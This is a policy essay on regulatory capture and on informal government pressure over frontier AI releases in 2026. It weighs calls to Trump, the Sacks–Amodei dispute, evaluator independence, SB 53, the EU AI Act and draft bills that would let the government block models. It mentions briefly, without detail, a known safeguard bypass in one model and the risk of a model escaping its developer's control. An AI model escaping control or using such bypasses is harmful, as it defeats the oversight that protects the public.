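The total of 249 is weak evidence of how common capture is, and Birhane and colleagues don't claim to measure that. They chose 25 of the articles from a collection about regulation and industry influence, and lobbying appeared in 40% of those. It appeared in only 3% of the other 75, which came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Two people read each article, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion.

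Birhane and colleagues also count a company's disregard for existing law as a mechanism of capture. A company can break copyright law without changing what any regulator does, so many of the instances they count would fail Carpenter and Moss's test. The Reuters articles they studied end in March 2025, before any of the talks over Mythos and GPT-5.6.

### The calls before the May signing

The best-documented attempt to influence the 2026 rules came just before Trump was due to sign the order on AI and cybersecurity on Thursday, May 21, with technology executives around him. Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, he spoke with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). He called off the signing hours beforehand.

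Fortune (2026) noted that Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto czar in late March, and that Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that develop advanced models. Semafor reported that the industry's push succeeded because it appealed to officials who wanted faster AI development, including some at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

The calls are good evidence that the callers tried to influence the decision, but the delay had other possible causes. One of Axios's sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. People in the industry also had practical objections, asking why the Treasury would lead work on software flaws and whether giving the government a model for up to 90 days would stop a developer from sharing it with allied countries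 for their own tests.

It is harder to show that the public lost. The June version shortened the review to at most 30 days, which gives government testers less time but also gets a useful model to defenders sooner. The GPT-5.6 preview took less than 15 days, but that is only one model, and officials had seen it weeks earlier.

The companies also had different interests. OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor, while the heads of two of its competitors helped to stop it. This fits poorly with the idea of an industry acting together. The episode is a clear case of private influence and a plausible but unproven case of capture. A record of what each caller asked for, compared with the changes in the text, would help to settle whether it was capture.

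### Sacks's charge against Amodei

Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for more than a year. In October 2025, while still at the White House, he wrote that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

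Sacks repeated the charge after Dario Amodei proposed legislation on November 30, 2026. The proposal included audits, outside evaluators and limits on the pace of development. Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, argued that these requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models, and that they wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

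The argument about fixed costs holds for expenses like audits and evaluators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. But a waiting period between models would cost a company more the more it earns from new models, so it would probably hurt the leaders most. It could also help them if every company had to wait and none could catch up.

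It therefore matters which models a law covers. In October, Sacks said some ideas in a bill he described as written by Anthropic could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The draft bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small companies. If the price halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today will cost $10 million in four years. Congress could avoid this by requiring regular updates to the threshold.

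Exempting every small model would also leave a gap. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly those that people can download and strip of most safeguards. In September, Sacks proposed relying on product liability instead of an approval system, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability avoids giving officials power over each release, but it mostly works after someone has been harmed and can identify who is responsible.

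Amodei's case builds on his "Race to the Top" idea, which holds that a careful company's example spreads because job candidates and customers press its competitors to match it. But competitors don't have to follow the example, and VandeHei and Allen quote his conclusion that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that Anthropic has taken first steps under its own proposal, such as working with embedded evaluators, and has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

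Amodei also admits to a "real tension" in this strategy. A leading company has more influence over others, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Karpf objects that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, his company is winning the race whose pace he wants to help set. Amodei also asks Congress to require something Anthropic already does, which fits the pattern that the former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues. But a company that had tried a safety measure and found it useful would be expected to do the same.

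Sacks has interests too. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, describes him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who steered policy to the industry's benefit. Wei and colleagues had already questioned whether some companies' accusations of capture were sincere. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses its title as the name for the tactic of alleging capture to block regulation. Both men's finances are a reason to check their arguments, though they don't show that either argument is wrong.

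The charge is premature by Carpenter and Moss's test, because Congress hasn't passed Amodei's plan and no regulation has changed. Some history also supports Amodei. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, says that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. It says the greater concern is that other groups, such as lawyers and teachers, might press a regulator to protect their work from AI.

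Amodei also made his proposal in public, where Sacks could criticize it in detail. Sacks had made his case to the president privately in May, and the public still doesn't know exactly what he asked for.

### When officials use their discretion for themselves

Officials can abuse private talks without any prompting from a company. They may reward friends, punish critics or demand something that has little to do with the risk. Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture doesn't cover this, because it requires the industry to be the cause. Observers can look for this kind of abuse by checking whether officials treat similar models alike and whether their demands would reduce the danger they describe.

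The strongest evidence of punishment comes from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. One federal court found unlawful retaliation, while another upheld part of the government's action. When OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work, it could see what had happened to a competitor that tried to negotiate. The Center for American Progress points out that OpenAI signed the day after the government moved against Anthropic.

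There is less evidence that officials reward companies that support them. Semafor reported that the White House had given OpenAI a "green light" to seek AI regulation in the states, although an earlier executive order threatened states that passed unwelcome AI rules. OpenAI had backed the president's draft order in May, but no report connects that support to the green light. Officials may have been rewarding an ally, or they may simply have liked the state rules OpenAI wanted.

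Demands for money are easier to recognize. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. The export controls were meant to protect national security, but the payments don't make the chips less useful to a foreign army. The closest parallel in the 2026 talks over models is the White House's objection to wider access to Mythos Preview, partly out of concern for the government's own supply of computing power.

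The Center for American Progress also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's outputs as a condition of its release. It gives no example, but the administration has already issued an order against what it calls "woke AI". The center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

In June, officials restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI, which counts against simple favoritism, but the terms were much harsher for Anthropic. Safety could explain the difference, because Fable 5 was already public and had a known bypass, but so could the two companies' records with the administration.

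Capture and favoritism can also reinforce each other. A company has more reason to court officials who can hurt it at will, and if those officials can grant favors, its competitors will ask for some too.

### A seat for public interest groups

Rotating staff and limiting officials' discretion make it harder for a company to capture its regulator, but they also hinder cooperation between the two. In the early 1990s the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite pointed out that the conditions that help a regulator and a company cooperate also make capture easier. Officials who deal with the same managers for years and can use their judgment may get problems fixed without a fight, but they may also become too friendly with those managers.

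Ayres and Braithwaite proposed bringing in a third party, an arrangement they called tripartism. A public interest group would get all the information the regulator has, a seat in the negotiations, and the same legal right as the regulator to take a company to court. If a company breaks an undertaking and a friendly official wants to overlook it, the group can still see the breach and act on it. The company therefore gains much less by befriending the official. Other groups can compete for the seat, which gives its holder a reason not to become too friendly with the company either.

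When regulators put informal pressure on AI developers, there is often no law to enforce, so the group would lack most of its power to sue. It could still object in the talks, publish a dissent or alert Congress.

Choosing the group is also hard. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* criticizes Ayres and Braithwaite for not taking the influence of interest groups seriously enough. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so no single group could speak for the public. In the talks over GPT-5.6, a civil liberties group might have opposed the list of approved customers, while a group worried about catastrophic risks might have wanted a longer preview. Two or three seats with fixed terms would represent more of these views, but each extra person makes a leak more likely.

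Classified or hazardous material limits what such a group could see, but probably less than officials would claim. Its members could ask why the maintainers of free software weren't among the first users, or whether another company's model had the same flaw, without seeing working attack code. Testers could tell them how serious they rated a flaw without revealing how to exploit it.

For the rest, they would need security clearances. As a precedent, the US court that approves secret surveillance has been able to appoint cleared outsiders since 2015 to argue against the government's position. But the government grants clearances and could refuse them to its sharpest critics. Cleared members also couldn't tell their own organizations much of what they learned. An independent body, such as Congress's audit office, could choose the members and record any clearances the government refused. It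 would have to choose them well in advance, because a clearance can take months, far longer than the GPT-5.6 preview lasted.

The remedy therefore looks workable for questions of fairness and procedure. It is weaker for judging whether a safeguard works, because few public interest groups have the staff to check.

### Evaluators and conflict-of-interest rules

Independent evaluators are better suited to technical questions. Those who work inside a company, as some now do at Anthropic, can test its claims directly, so officials don't have to take the company's word. But an evaluator who finds that a classifier works has no special authority to say which customers should get a model first.

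American conflict-of-interest law generally bars federal officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver, and the White House gave Sacks waivers in 2025. These rules apply to officials, so they don't stop an executive from calling the president. Lobbying disclosures may not reveal the call either, because an individual usually counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the time they work for a client.

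| Problem | Public interest seat | Independent evaluators | Conflict-of-interest rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials rely on a company's facts | Helps if the group has experts | Helps most | Little effect |
| An official owns shares or wants a job | May expose it | Little effect | Helps most |
| Only large companies get a hearing | Helps most | Little effect | Little effect |
| Officials punish a critic | Provides a witness | Shows whether the risk was real | Helps only if money is involved |
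| The material is hazardous | Needs clearances and limits | Needs strict security | No access needed |

Evaluators can also have a conflict of interest if the company they examine chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a solution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. Their experiment assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their emissions. A similar fund for AI, paid for by developers but run by someone else, would be harder to set up because so few people can do the evaluations. But it would at least stop developers from replacing evaluators who find too many problems.

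## When informal pressure should give way to binding rules

Giving a public interest group a seat in the talks, or paying evaluators from an independent fund, would probably require a law. A legislature that passes one also has to decide whether officials should still rely on requests at all. Legal scholars were debating this question well before frontier models existed.

### The case for threats and the replies to it

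In *Agency Threats*, the legal scholar Tim Wu (2011) defended threats as a way to regulate industries that change quickly. Wu used "threat" to mean a speech, warning letter or private meeting in which officials tell companies how to behave and warn of action if they don't. One of his examples was a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including customers' freedom to use the applications they chose. No rule required this. The next year the FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. Within a month the company settled and paid $15,000.

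In *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*, Jerry Brito (2014) of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, compared regulating by threat to a protection racket. Nathan Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, accepted that threats can be useful at first but warned that agencies get stuck relying on them.

Wu starts from the danger of writing a rule too early. Officials have to guess where a new industry is heading, and a formal rule can preserve a bad guess for years. Frontier AI fits this description very well. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years, models went from hardly producing one usable line of software to writing most of the leading developers' code. Brito replied to Wu that officials who know too little to write a rule also know too little to make a good threat. That objection is fair, although officials can usually drop a mistaken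 request faster than they can repeal a rule.

Writing binding rules early is much riskier for technical thresholds than for procedure. A law that states who may hold back a model, how long a review may last and where a developer can appeal doesn't go out of date when a better model appears. Most complaints about the government's conduct in June 2026 concerned these questions.

Wu also assumed that without threats an agency must either make law or let companies set an industry's norms without public input. Brito called this a false dilemma, because agencies can also hold inquiries and workshops or issue emergency rules. This reply works less well for AI. An agency can issue an emergency rule only if Congress has given it authority over the subject, and the June order on frontier models invoked no statute that would support a mandatory review. Officials worried about GPT-5.6 could ask OpenAI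 to wait, stretch the export laws again, or do nothing.

Wu thought private threats were especially useful when an agency doesn't yet know the facts, because a letter can stop the activity. The example was a set of Federal Trade Commission (FTC) letters about clothing sold as bamboo that might really be rayon. Brito found that the FTC had sent them to 78 retailers, apparently without evidence that those retailers had mislabeled anything. The FTC could have gathered more evidence first. Stopping an activity before investigating it makes sense if the possible harm is very large and the pause is short. Mislabeled clothing doesn't meet that standard, though a cyberattack on hospitals might.

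Wu also assumes that threats do little harm, since a company can ignore them and officials can retract them. Brito pointed out that a threat nobody had to take seriously wouldn't change anyone's behavior. The main example in Brito's reply is Maxfield & Oberton, which sold small magnetic balls called Buckyballs as a desk toy. Some children swallowed magnets of this kind and suffered blocked intestines. The company added warnings and cooperated in a recall, but Brito writes that threats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission eventually drove it out of business.

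Later events weaken Brito's example. The commission adopted a formal rule against such magnets in 2014, a court struck it down in 2016, and calls to American poison centers about swallowed magnets then rose sharply. The commission was probably right about the danger, even if it treated the company badly. Official pressure has so far delayed frontier developers by days or weeks, which they can withstand much more easily than a start-up can. But if they never dare to refuse, Wu's claim that they can will remain untested.

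Wu's weakest premise is that officials will represent the public well, which Wu admits is a matter of faith. Brito thought this faith was misplaced and argued that formal procedure at least limits what officials can do. The record from 2026 mostly supports Brito. Government testers found real flaws, but the White House also wanted to protect its own supply of computing power, and the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to loosen its safety limits.

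### When the temporary arrangement doesn't end

Wu defended threats only for industries that are changing fast and conceded that they are much harder to justify once an industry has settled. Brito objected that nobody can say precisely when that happens. The problem is worse for frontier AI, because the industry may not settle before its models become far more dangerous. Under Wu's test, officials could then keep relying on threats indefinitely.

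Cortez describes how the FDA responded to a wave of software-based medical devices in the late 1980s with informal guidance instead of binding rules. That guidance became outdated as computers transformed medicine. Cortez argues that companies and officials get used to a weak arrangement, and that it usually takes a tragedy or some other large failure to change it. The FCC did better in this account because it soon turned its threats into binding rules.

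The FCC's success is less clear than Cortez suggests. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had no authority to enforce its internet principles against Comcast, a cable company. The FCC then adopted formal rules, and the same court struck down most of them in 2014. An agency can't turn a request into a binding rule if it lacks the power to make that rule. The White House is in much the same position with frontier models, so only Congress can turn its requests into law.

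Waiting for a disaster to prompt Congress to act would be a poor plan. Wildeford gives the example of the Austin Dam, whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. An AI disaster could be much larger and might come with less warning. Wildeford also notes that aviation had decades to turn voluntary practices into regulation.

It would be better to end the informal period on a fixed date than to wait for a judgment that the industry has settled. Cortez suggests that agencies worried about acting too early should experiment with timing rules. Congress could, for example, pass a simple law that lets officials hold back models but expires after two years unless renewed. Lawmakers would then have to look at the evidence even if nothing had gone wrong.

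Ramiro Álvarez Ugarte (2026) differs from all three in *Ruling by bullying*, arguing that threats of regulation are a normal early stage of policymaking and that courts outside the United States haven't treated them as a legal problem. The proposed remedy is more transparency about contacts between officials and companies. Publishing those contacts would expose abuses, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to stop a dangerous model if its developer refused an informal request.

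### Three ways a promise becomes law

Companies have already written down much of what a law might require, so a legislature can start from their voluntary commitments. Wildeford sees this as one advantage of such commitments, since lawmakers can find out whether a practice is workable before they impose it.

The most direct way to make companies' voluntary promises binding is to require them by statute. California did this with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Companies at the Seoul summit had promised to publish safety frameworks, and SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow one, whether or not they made that promise. This requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

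These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 mostly requires companies to keep commitments they choose themselves. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore allows changes like Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its commitment to pause training. It also gives California no power to block a model.

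The European Union took the steps in a different order. It passed its AI Act in 2024, then had independent experts draft a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which it published in July 2025. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents, and the code describes how to do so. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it as evidence that they comply with the act, while others have to show compliance in some other adequate way.

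Most leading American developers signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to judge how well these powers work, but as in China, developers can at least see from the law what may happen if they refuse.

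The third way is to sue over a broken promise, which needs no new law because the FTC can already act against companies that deceive consumers. In 2014, Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had misled users by promising that their messages would disappear. An AI company that falsely claimed to have tested a model could face a similar case. SB 53 also specifically bans materially false statements about whether a developer is following its framework.

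Deception is harder to prove when a promise is vague. A company that says it "may" use a safeguard has promised almost nothing, and one that openly changes its policy before changing its conduct hasn't obviously misled anyone. Lawyers may therefore advise companies to promise less. A legal duty to publish a framework with specified contents would leave companies less room to do so.

Negligence law can apply even to companies that made no promises. Wildeford cites work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung on how courts might hold a developer liable, for example if its AI carelessly created a computer worm. To decide what reasonable care requires, courts often look at what similar companies do. If most frontier developers test their models for dangerous cyber abilities, a company that skips the tests will find its decision harder to defend. But following common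 practice doesn't always protect a company. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry didn't carry them either.

Such lawsuits come after the harm, and a victim still has to trace the damage to the developer's carelessness. They give companies a reason to be careful but can't stop a particular release.

### Do voluntary pledges delay laws?

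Critics worry that promises will replace laws instead of leading to them. When seven companies signed the White House commitments in 2023, Ee and O'Brien wondered whether the pledges would become a foundation for regulation or an obstacle to it.

There is good reason to suspect the second. According to Álvarez Ugarte, companies can use partial concessions to weaken officials' commitment to regulating. The European carmakers' pledge held off a binding limit on emissions for about a decade. More than three years after the White House commitments, Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models.

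Britain offers some further evidence. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the country would not rush to regulate AI and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand, which is nearly identical to Wu's first premise. The following week, companies at Bletchley Park agreed to government testing. The testing has continued since then, but Britain has not passed an AI law.

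California passed SB 53, which is built around the same idea as the Seoul frameworks, within a year of the deadline for those frameworks. Anthropic, which already had a framework, endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. A company that has already paid for a safety practice has less reason to fight a law that requires it, and may even want its competitors to bear the same cost.

Congress's inaction also has a simpler explanation than the pledges. Republicans have done little to pass limits on AI, following Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). They might well have done as little without any voluntary commitments.

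Pledges probably delay a law mainly when a government is already reluctant to pass one, because it can cite them as a reason to wait. Historians could test this by checking whether lawmakers who opposed a bill gave existing pledges as their reason. Governments could reduce the risk of delay by setting a date to decide whether to legislate when they accept a pledge.

### Who could block a model, and on what grounds

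Several American proposals from late 2026 would give the government clear legal power over frontier models. Anthropic had called for such power in June in its Advanced AI Framework, which would cover only companies spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to the Miami Herald's *White House orders early access to new OpenAI models*.

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

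Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours after an assessment to report such a risk. A judge in Washington could then halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That would leave in place the conflict of interest that the pollution experiment in Gujarat was designed to remove.

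The figures of 50 people and $1 billion also appear in SB 53, where they help define the catastrophic risks that a company's framework must address. Anthropic's draft used them to limit when the government could act, and added that the danger must be imminent. That threshold may be far too high for deciding when to stop a company, even if the figures are sensible for deciding what its framework should cover. A model that made a biological attack somewhat more likely over the next two years might never meet the test. If Anthropic's account of the flaw in Fable 5 is right, the June directive would have fallen far short of it.

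Safety advocates objected that Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei's November plan went considerably further. It would let the government block a model's release, training or use inside a company if these posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". The plan, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls for a well-defined administrative process so that officials don't make arbitrary decisions in secret. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would have to test frontier models. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and an agency could extend the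 wait.

"Unacceptable" is a much lower and vaguer standard than the one in the October draft. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the blocking power but thinks disputed judgment calls are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment. An appeal would matter more under the November plan because a judge couldn't simply check whether officials had met a numerical test.

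Lifland's main complaint is that the plan is too weak. The group estimates, with high uncertainty, that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would prefer an immediate pause in AI research and development while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei writes that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan has had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, though Lifland called it a step in the right direction.

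In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Center for American Progress names two other bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of the same problems. The center proposes a temporary power for the president, subject to court review and possibly a congressional override. Its conditions would also cover open models.

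| | Who decides | Grounds | Time limits | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice in June 2026 | Commerce Department and White House offices | No published standard | None | Almost none |
| Anthropic's October draft | A judge, after a report to the Commerce Department | Imminent risk to over 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage | 72 hours for evaluators to report | The judge |
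| The November plan | A federal agency | Unacceptable risk to the public | 60 to 90 days before a model helps build others | A defined administrative process |
| The think tank's proposal | The president | A risk that Congress would define | Temporary, with no number of days | Courts, disclosure and possibly Congress |

The proposals also differ on state laws. The Senate draft would override them, and Anthropic's October draft would override some. In November Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly be a floor and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports these passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Whether federal law overrides state laws could matter as much as the blocking power. If Congress replaced SB 53 with a power that officials could use only in an emergency, developers might have fewer duties the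 rest of the time than they have now.

The length of time the government can hold a model needs more attention. The dispute over Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13. A law could let officials hold a model for up to 21 days on their own authority, with written reasons, and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Both June cases would have fitted within that limit, and neither company would have had to guess when the restriction might end.

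A statute wouldn't end informal pressure, since companies would often agree to a delay to avoid an order. But they would know what an order required, and officials would find it harder to threaten one without grounds. Congress would also need to say whether the Commerce Department could still use export controls against a model that passed the new test. Otherwise officials could bypass the statute whenever its conditions were inconvenient.

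Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Stanton reports that their leaders want a bill. They would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

### The Manchester Compact

National laws do not cover developers in other countries. On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

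The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could reach the countries that matter most. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will probably require international coordination, because the American lead over China is too short for a long unilateral slowdown. But wording that both governments could accept may be too general to bind either. Incident disclosure is probably the most promising part, because SB 53 and the AI Act already require it and countries could start by agreeing on a common reporting form.

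Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. The compact, which is meant to keep humans in control, could therefore become another pledge that postpones a law. Britain could guard against this by publishing a draft bill before the G20 summit, which would show other governments what it is prepared to require of companies at home.
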